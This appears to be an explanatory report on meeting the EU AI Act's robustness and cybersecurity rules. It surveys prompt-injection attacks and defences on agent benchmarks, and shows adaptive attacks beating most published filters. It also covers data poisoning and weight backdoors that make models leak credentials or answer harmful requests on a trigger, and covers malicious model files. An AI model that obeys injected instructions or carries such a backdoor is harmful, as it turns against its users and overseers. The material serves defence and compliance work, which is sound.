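Suppose a company sells a recruitment system in several EU countries. It has fine-tuned a general-purpose model on 60,000 past applications, each labelled with the employer's decision. A training college wants its graduates to get more interviews. Over a year it submits 120 fake applications that mention its course, and an accomplice in one employer's personnel department marks them all as successful. The fakes are 0.2 percent of the data, but the model may learn to treat the course's name as a sign of a good applicant.

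The provider should start with a written assessment of who might want to poison the data, how many records they could add or change, and what harm would follow. Without this assessment, nobody can judge whether the other measures are appropriate. The provider can then offer evidence for each of the five tasks in Article 15.

| Task | Evidence the provider could offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
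| Prevent | Records of where each application came from and who could change it, with a hash of each approved dataset | The fakes came through an approved employer |
| Detect | Results of a trial in which staff plant poisoned records and see how many their checks find | A real attacker may be subtler |
| Respond | The log of an exercise in which staff suspended the scoring and read applications by hand | Staff may be slower if the attack comes without warning |
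| Resolve | Proof that the provider can remove bad records and retrain the model from a clean copy | It must first know which records are bad |
| Control | Limits on the damage, such as human review of a random sample of rejected applicants | Reviewers may defer to the score |

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides evidence of compliance into controls and tests. Controls are procedures and records that show someone is responsible and let others trace what happened. Tests measure how the system behaves. The provider needs both, because good records don't make poisoned data safe, and a good test result gives little assurance if anyone can change the data afterwards.

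Suppose that in the detection trial, staff plant 120 fake applications that favour an invented course, and the provider's checks find 108 of them, or 90 percent. The staff then train a test copy of the model on the data with the other 12 still in it, and give it 300 CVs from unsuitable applicants, each mentioning the course. If none of these reaches the shortlist, the provider can be about 95 percent confident that mentioning the course gets fewer than 1 in 100 such applicants shortlisted.

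This result applies only to that phrase and that way of poisoning. A backdoor with a different trigger could still be in the model, and nobody can test every phrase. The provider should therefore repeat the trial with several kinds of poisoning, some designed by people who didn't write the checks.

If the provider does no fine-tuning, as in the system that Punzi and colleagues describe, it has no training data of its own to inspect. It can ask the model's developer for documents about the developer's data checks, have the developer promise in the contract to report any poisoning, and verify that the model file is the one the developer released. It can also test the model from outside. This evidence is weaker, but the provider can't produce records that only the developer has. An assessor might reasonably ask whether the provider requested those records and whether another supplier would have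 provided them.

It is still unclear whether finding 90 percent of the fakes is enough. The provider would have a good case if the remaining fakes had no measurable effect, applicants could easily get a human review, and better checks would have rejected many genuine applications. It would have a poor case if a free tool would have found 99 percent of them.

For recruitment systems, the provider makes this judgement itself. Under the AI Act, either the provider or an outside body assesses conformity, depending on the system. Recruitment systems fall under the first procedure, called internal control, so nobody outside the company has to examine the evidence before the system goes on sale. A national authority may ask for the evidence later, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and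 Cybersecurity*.

### Whether the terms are too vague

Article 15 sets goals without parameters, metrics or thresholds. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make this criticism about robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. They argue that nobody can test whether a system is robust in general, because a tester has to know which aspect of its performance must remain stable and which disturbances it must withstand.

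Researchers have used different robustness tests on two systems that diagnose disease from medical images. They tested the first, for kidney cancer, with six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. They tested the second, for tuberculosis, by training it on X-rays from China and trying it on X-rays from the United States. Both tests are reasonable, and both sets of researchers could claim to have tested robustness, but the kidney cancer test did not measure how the system copes with a new population, and the tuberculosis test did not measure how it withstands attacks.

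The same problem affects cybersecurity. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, says that whether a system's protections are strong and appropriate must be assessed in context and has no simple yes or no answer. Even practical checks based on the law can lack a pass mark. Buscemi and colleagues list a single method for verifying robustness to attacks, red teaming (tests in which people play the attacker). The assessor is to examine whether it took place, so a provider could satisfy the check with a weak test.

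Another criticism concerns how Article 15 separates robustness from cybersecurity. In machine learning, "robustness" covers both accidental disturbances and deliberate attacks, but Article 15 addresses errors and faults in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5. Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck analysed this mismatch in a paper for the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

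The separation matters because one paragraph requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, while the other requires it to be simply "resilient" to attacks. Suppose a recruitment system gives far too high a score to a CV with an unusual layout. The failure is a matter of robustness if the applicant chose the layout because he liked it, but of cybersecurity if he chose it to confuse the model. The provider sees the same file and score either way, and may never learn why he chose it.

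Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but not explicitly for cybersecurity. Benchmarks for resisting deliberate attacks might therefore be left out, although the Commission could include them under "any other relevant performance metrics".

The awkwardness may do little harm in practice. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), which examined an earlier draft of the Act, concluded that the parts of Article 15 together cover what engineers traditionally mean by resilience. A provider must comply with both paragraphs and can test unusual layouts and hostile ones in the same session. Problems are more likely if separate standards set different pass marks for the two.

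The main argument for open wording is that a fixed list of attacks or tests goes out of date. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before companies connected language models to their email and databases. A list of mandatory tests from that year would probably have focused on altered images and might have omitted instructions hidden in a CV. The Act's phrase "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" covers those instructions without an amendment.

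Tamponi and colleagues accept that standards and benchmarks become outdated quickly. They propose general standards for shared principles, more specific ones for each field, and a repository of recommended tests that the standards bodies would keep up to date with help from providers. A repository could be updated for new attacks much faster than a standard can. But it would need staff and money, and providers might be reluctant to share what they learned from their failures.

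Standards specific to recruitment may also have to wait. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the standards organisations postponed new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request until they had finished the enquiries on the standards covered by that request.

A fixed list is even less suitable for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks after deployment. A recruitment agent that searches the web for candidates, writes to them and arranges interviews encounters new software and new text every day. A test done before launch may be a poor guide to the attacks the agent will face a month later.

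A fixed list of tests would go out of date, which justifies letting providers choose their tests but not what they record about them. A standard could require every provider to set a pass mark before testing and to state that mark, which attackers it considered, how much poisoned data it planted and what result it got. These requirements would apply equally well to future attacks. The draft standard prEN 18282 has sections on most of these subjects, and its final wording will determine how much a provider must disclose. If customers also received the results, an employer choosing between two recruitment systems could see that one provider had found 90 percent of the planted records and the other had not tested for them.

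## Defences against hostile inputs

Article 15 requires some providers to make their AI systems resilient. If the system classifies images, the provider can sometimes prove that no small change to an image will alter the model's answer. Nobody can prove anything similar about a language model that reads emails or CVs, so its defenders rely on tests and on software around the model that limits what its output can do.

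### Small changes to images

Let f(x) be the label that a model correctly gives to an input x. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers measure size in several ways. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single colour value in the image, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, gives 8/255 in the maximum norm as the standard limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an attacker may move each of them by up to 8, which a person might hardly notice.

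Adversarial training adds such examples to the model's training. The developer looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where y is the correct label and the loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The training software goes through four steps for each batch of images:

1. It calculates how a small change to each colour value would affect the loss.
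2. It moves every value a little in the direction that increases the loss, then trims the change to stay within ε.
3. It repeats these two steps, often about ten times.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to give the altered image its correct label.

Training with ten rounds of attack takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that only training that generates fresh attacks in this way has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it included.

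Developers have also tended to overrate their defences. Talluri reports that when researchers re-tested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks, they measured lower accuracy than the original tests had in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. One cause is gradient masking, where a defence distorts the calculation in step 1 so that the attack software fails even though the weakness remains. Other researchers tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models, and under the worst of these attacks the models did worse than random guessing.

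Randomised smoothing offers a proof. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of that label, and pB an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. No change with a Euclidean norm below the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90 percent of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28.

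The formula holds because an attacker's change only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. A shift of length d can lower the leading label's probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raise the runner-up's to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The answer is safe until these two values meet, at d = R. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64, and both values are 50 percent at that distance.

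A radius of 0.64 is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the developer scales these to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.64 spread evenly across the image moves each value by about 3 of the original 255 steps. Moving every value by 8 steps, as the standard benchmark allows, gives a change of 1.74, far outside the guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't show that the original answer was right. It doesn't cover rotating an image or putting a sticker in one corner, because these are large changes in the Euclidean norm even if a person would still recognise the picture. More noise can increase the radius, but it usually makes the model less accurate. The developer has to estimate pA from a limited number of runs, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Each query also takes many runs instead of one.

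There is no equally useful way to measure the size of a change to text. Changing "no fever" to "new fever" in a patient's notes alters two characters and reverses the meaning, while an attacker who plants instructions in a letter can add whole paragraphs.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When a nurse asks an AI triage assistant about a referral letter, the language model receives the developer's instructions, the nurse's question and the letter as one sequence of tokens. The developer can put markers around the letter, but the markers are only more tokens. Nothing inside the model reliably stops it from following instructions planted in the letter, whether or not planting them is a crime.

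Vassilev and colleagues compared prompt injection to SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns that this comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever a visitor types as data. Language models have no equivalent, so the NCSC says prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

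This is a judgement about current language models rather than a proof. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can cause to misuse its privileges. An organisation that can't tolerate that risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task. He also passes on the rule that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. Under this rule, the triage assistant could not reorder the waiting list while reading a patient's letter.

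### Fixed and adaptive tests

Researchers often test agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that includes a bank and a travel agency. The agent works on a user's task while one of the documents or messages it reads contains planted instructions. The attack success rate is the share of cases where the agent does what the attacker wanted, and utility is the share of the user's tasks that it completes. AgentDojo originally had 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. According to Talluri, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69 percent of the tasks without an attack and 45 percent under attack.

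The attacks that come with AgentDojo are fixed, so a defence can score well by blocking their wording. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, using automated search, specially trained attack models and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

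The researchers' figures can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested each one on the benchmarks its developers had used. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, inside information such as a filter's confidence score. A criminal might have less of both. They didn't test any design that restricts what the whole system can do, an approach several of them had helped develop.

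*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of defences against a weaker attacker. The attacker is a language model that gets six attempts to improve the planted text, and its only feedback is how often earlier versions worked. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to attack, on 389 AgentDojo cases.

| Defence | How it works | Utility without attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
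|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter that rewrites the text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to a policy based on the user's request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
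| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to a plan, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Checks that sensitive values come from the user | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading, and tracks where data came from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written text. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

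The choice of model can matter more than the added defence. With no defence, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed attack in 0.3 percent of cases and the adaptive one in 1.8 percent. The 1.8 percent figure is lower than the adaptive result for any defence on GPT-4o-mini except CaMeL. But six attempts are few, and a more persistent attacker might do better against Haiku too.

### Filters that look for injected text

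A filter is usually a small classifier that checks each document before the agent reads it and scores how closely the text resembles an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the software removes the text or stops the task. Filters are easy to add because the developer doesn't have to change the main model.

A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but prevents the agent from completing more of its legitimate tasks. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but it also removed harmless text that the agent needed, so the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.7 to 43.9 percent. The adaptive attack still succeeded in 28 percent of cases. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers with more information succeeded in 71 percent of cases against PIGuard and more than 90 percent against three other filters.

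Filters work worst when the user asks the AI to follow whatever instructions a document contains. Ma and colleagues separated requests that state exactly what to do from open requests such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17 percent of the exact requests and 54 percent of the open ones, though only 24 cases were open. In an open request, the attacker's text can look like one more item on the list, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands has little to detect.

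MELON, another detector, checks the agent's behaviour instead of the wording of its inputs. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the documents. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the documents rather than the user. Nasr and colleagues got past MELON in 76 percent of cases without using knowledge of how it worked, and in 95 percent with that knowledge.

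Filters still stop careless attackers. The NCSC advises caution about lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword, and about any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

### Training models to separate sources

A developer can instead try to teach the model which text to obey. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above anything in a document or web page. StruQ and SecAlign draw a sharper line between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The training works roughly like this:

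1. The developer creates a separate message type for untrusted data.
2. The developer takes ordinary tasks and plants simulated injections in the data.
3. In StruQ, the model learns to produce the answer that ignores the injection. In SecAlign, it compares pairs of answers and learns to prefer the one that ignores the injection over the one that follows it.

At best this creates a strong tendency rather than a guarantee, because the model still processes both message types with the same weights. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tested. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2 percent of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, but Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96 percent.

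Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, trace part of the weakness to how the model learns from its mistakes. An answer often does what the user asked and then adds a sentence that the attacker wanted. Earlier methods judged the whole answer at once, so the model couldn't learn which part was wrong. SecOPD judges each token separately. The model being trained answers a prompt that contains an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model calculates how likely each token of that answer would have been if the injection had not been there. The training signal for a token is

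log(probability without the injection) − log(probability with it)

Suppose a word in the attacker's sentence has a probability of 0.5 with the injection and 0.001 without it. Its signal is about −6.2, which strongly discourages the word. A word in the proper answer, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 with and without the injection, gets a signal of about +0.18.

Peng and colleagues applied this to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and then trained another model to attack the result. The attacker had ten tries at each of 1,024 text tasks, and one success was enough. They trained a separate attacker for each row of the table.

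| Training | Adaptive attack, text tasks | Fixed attack, AgentDojo | AgentDojo utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per answer | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

A rate of 9 percent after ten tries is a large improvement, and among the best published in 2026 for a defence inside the model. But the adaptive test covered only text answers. Peng and colleagues ran only a fixed attack on AgentDojo, where the agent uses tools, and earlier defences also did well on that. The researchers say that stronger attacks may break the model, and that the method needs software that already identifies which text to trust.

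### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Other designs aim to prevent harm even when an injection succeeds. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs, which share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

A simple defence for an email assistant is to fix its plan in advance. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, the assistant commits to two actions, reading the calendar and writing to the boss's address, before it reads anything. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third action, but it can still change what the email says.

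*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between a privileged language model, which plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined one, which reads that text but has no tools. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, which adds tags, called capabilities, that list each value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

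Suppose a user asks her assistant to send the March accounts to the address in Bob's latest email. The privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line.

| Line of the program | What happens | Tag on the result |
|---|---|---|
| email = latest_email("Bob") | The interpreter fetches the email | Untrusted |
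| address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email) | The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address | Untrusted, because it came from the email |
| accounts = find_file("March accounts") | The interpreter fetches the file | Readable only by the user and her accountant |
| send_email(address, accounts) | The interpreter checks its policy before sending | |

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model wrote the program before the system fetched the email, so the program has no step that forwards the inbox. The quarantined model may follow the hidden instruction, but it has no tools and can only return an address.

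A better attack makes the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. The plan stays the same, but the accounts would go to the wrong person. The tags record that the address came from an untrusted email and that the stranger isn't one of the file's permitted readers, so the policy blocks the file from being sent. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user for confirmation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case in a formal language and confirms that the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it.

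The interpreter would also stop the legitimate request, because Bob isn't on the list either. If users have to confirm every request, they may tire of it and approve the stranger's address without looking. Someone therefore has to write policies that prevent theft without blocking ordinary work.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design after what he called "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years. CaMeL comes close to doing for an agent what parameterised queries do for a database, because it enforces the separation of instructions from data outside the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists some remaining gaps, including the lack of a machine-checked proof that secret data can't influence public outputs without permission, and the risk that a program's running time might still reveal something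 about the data.

CaMeL also checks each action only when the program reaches it, so an agent may work for an hour before the interpreter blocks the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the entire program before it starts. Their method can enforce rules about the whole sequence of actions, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens, but it may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

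There is strong evidence that CaMeL stops attacks, but its effect on task performance is disputed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Ma and colleagues also found that few attacks succeeded, at most 1.8 percent on any of five models. But even without an attack, the agents completed only 26 to 53 percent of their tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63 to 90 percent without it. Ma and colleagues used mostly small, cheap models and left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which may explain part of the difference. CaMeL's design also makes open-ended requests difficult. If the user says "do everything on my to-do list", the privileged model can't plan the actions without reading the list.

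Less strict designs lose less utility on AgentDojo, but this isn't always true on other benchmarks. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's utility from 46.7 to 6.7 percent. ROPE kept it at 43.3 percent and held the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.9 percent, probably the best balance of utility and security in these tests. Xinhang Ma is the first author of both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful.

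None of these designs protects a judgement that depends on the untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model read each document and return only a simple value, such as a number. In a recruitment system, this would stop an applicant's hidden text from lowering his rivals' scores, but the text could still raise his own. A hidden line in a referral letter could also make the triage assistant rate that patient as urgent without breaking any rule about tools. A nurse would still have to check the rating against the patient's symptoms.

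### Testing tools and what a pass means

Several open-source tools let providers run such tests themselves. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started, supplies attacks and defences for machine learning models, including image classifiers. Garak tests language models with prompts from about 100 categories of known attack. PyRIT automates attacks that develop over several turns of conversation.

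A pass means that the attacks in that version of the tool failed at the settings the tester chose. Even hundreds of failed attempts provide almost no evidence about how the system would fare against an attacker who studies it and writes a new attack. Nasr and colleagues write that all a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Test results can depend heavily on how strong the attacks are. On text tasks tested by Peng and colleagues, 5.5 percent of simple adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 94 percent of those from a trained attacker. A provider that ran only the simple attacks would have reported that the model was secure.

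The scoring can also be wrong. Many tools use a language model to decide whether an attack worked, and that model makes mistakes and can be manipulated. Peng and colleagues found that their benchmark's own method, which searched for a particular word, was unreliable. Instead, they counted an attack as successful only if two models, asked three times each, agreed every time that it had worked.

A useful test report gives the tool's version, the number of attempts, whether the attacker could adapt, how the tester judged success, and how many ordinary tasks the system still completed. It also needs a date, because attacks and defences change. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers have to keep monitoring new attacks and updating their defences.

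Monitoring a live system can catch attacks that testing missed. Attackers usually need several tries, so the NCSC recommends logging failed tool calls as a possible early sign of an attack. This helps less if the attacker can practise on their own account with the same vendor, because the failures will then be in the vendor's logs and not the target's.

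## Defences against tampered training data and model files

An intruder who tampers with a model before it is deployed can affect everyone who later uses it, whereas a hostile input usually affects only the task in which the model processes it. The intruder can change the training data, the trained weights, or the software and settings that come with the weights.

Malicious code is the most familiar of these threats. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malware in a model's files so that just loading the model runs it. In May 2026 someone published on Hugging Face a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal details from text. The copy's setup program stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets on Windows computers. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging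 Face* (2026), the copy had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number.

Poisoned data and altered weights contain no program. Attackers can also tamper with the chat template, a small text file that arranges a user's messages in the format the model expects. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes templates that add hidden instructions whenever the user's text contains a trigger phrase, without changing the weights.

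| What the intruder changes | Why a malware scan can miss it | Why a test of the model's answers can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The documents are ordinary text | The model behaves normally without the trigger |
| Weights | They are only numbers, and nobody has a list of harmful ones | The model behaves normally without the trigger |
| Chat template | The hidden instructions are plain text | The template adds nothing without the trigger |
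| Program code | The code may be new, or may download the harmful part later | The answers may be perfectly good while the code steals data |

### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison because they learn from so much text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

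The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The rest received either half or twice that amount. The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

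They measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the documents' smaller share of the data.

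The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked. So a hospital that suspects someone has poisoned its triage notes can't expect to fix the problem by adding more good notes.

The number 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250, and their largest model is small by current standards. They also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal files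 in particular circumstances might need more examples.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which seems feasible for web text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

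### Backdoors in open models

Someone who can retrain a finished model may need even less data. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, used ten poisoned examples to make an open model write code that attackers could exploit. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

The security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented accelerator. When the model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI and encountered the backdoor's trigger, it leaked the project's credentials, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

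Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, altered a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose 176 billion parameters include a large store of values that it looks up and mixes into its calculations. They changed only the 32.8 million parameters that control this mixing, or 0.019 percent of the model. They then sent it harmful requests, each wrapped in a jailbreak. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer. Each of the two columns comes from a separately altered copy.

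| Model | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without the trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with the trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, without the trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with the trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

On HarmBench without the trigger, the altered model gave one harmful answer and the original gave two. A buyer relying on this safety test would have had a slight reason to prefer the altered copy. The AdvBench copy answered 84 of 100 general knowledge questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference few buyers would notice. The backdoor failed about half the time on HarmBench, but it may still be useful to an attacker who can send many requests.

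These experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not that they are common. Fogel and colleagues say they have not estimated how many published models contain backdoors.

### Safe formats, scanning and isolation

A buyer should deal with malicious code first, because it can do harm before anyone tests the model. Many developers have distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run code when a program opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so opening the file doesn't run any code. Safetensors doesn't protect the buyer from other files in the same download, and some models need their own Python code to run.

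Scanners check these files for known malware and suspicious commands. They catch careless attackers, but researchers at the security company F5, quoted by Help Net Security, warn against treating a repository's scan as a guarantee of safety. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public website, so its makers could change what it did without changing the repository.

Model updates need scanning as well as first releases. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* describes malware in five "uncensored" models, which their makers advertise as free of restrictions. Two of them contained malware when they first appeared in mid-November 2026, but nothing in them could run it until an update to their chat templates on 26 November. A user who tried the first version and then accepted the update automatically would have wrongly believed the model was safe.

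Scanners miss some threats, so a buyer should first open a new model on an isolated machine with no internet connection and no useful passwords. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends this isolation, along with signed files and minimal permissions. Isolation would have left the fake Privacy Filter with little to steal and no way to send it out. It does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, which remains in the model after deployment.

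### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a buyer check that a model is the one its publisher released:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release. Changing even one number in a file produces a completely different hash.
2. The publisher lists the files with their hashes and signs the list with a private key.
3. The buyer gets the matching public key from a source it trusts, such as the publisher's own website, and uses it to check the signature.
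4. The buyer computes the hash of each file it received and compares it with the list.
5. The buyer's software loads the model only if everything matches.

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's triage assistant downloads an open model from a mirror site to build the assistant's next version. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash of the file received |
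|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Weights, part 2 | a94b | 03d8 |
| Chat template | 5f20 | 5f20 |
| Settings | e6b7 | e6b7 |

Part 2 of the weights doesn't match, so the vendor rejects the download. An intruder who controlled the mirror could replace a94b in the list with 03d8, but the publisher's signature would no longer match the list. The intruder could sign the new list with another key, but the vendor's software accepts only the publisher's key. The vendor needs to get that key from somewhere other than the download page, because a fake page can carry a fake key as well as copied text. The people behind the false Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's description.

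Suppose the vendor downloads the model again and all four hashes match. The vendor now knows that it has exactly the files the publisher signed, but not that those files are free of tampering. If 250 poisoned documents got into the publisher's training data, or an employee altered the weights before signing, the signed model contains the backdoor and every hash still matches.

Fogel and colleagues built a verifier of this kind. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected their altered copy, although tests of the models' answers could hardly tell the two apart. A hash check detects a change to 0.019 percent of the weights as reliably as a change to all of them. But the list has to cover every part of the model. Their attack did not change the table of stored values or the main body of the model, so a verifier that checked only those parts would have accepted the altered copy.

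In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on managing the risks of open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, the paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming what a file is before testing what it does, because a test result applies only to the copy tested. If a vendor can't show that its copy is the publisher's, it can't rely on the publisher's safety tests, and its own tests may miss a backdoor trigger. If a model has no signature, the paper recommends recording its integrity as an open risk.

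The rule helps most when the publisher is careful and honest. A valid signature from an unknown account shows only that the account signed the files. Signatures also stop matching when someone compresses, merges or fine-tunes a model, even for good reasons. The person who makes the change then has to sign the new version and record which model it came from.

### Records of data and components

A model bill of materials lists the base model, the datasets, any later additions and the software that went into a model, preferably with a version and hash for each. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, a hospital with such a list can quickly see whether its triage assistant depends on that model.

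These lists are often incomplete. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced models with known security problems through program code, software packages, derived models and finished applications, and found that existing records only partly link them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that an open model is often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries. If one person in the chain doesn't record the parent model, everyone further along is unable to trace the model's origins past that point.

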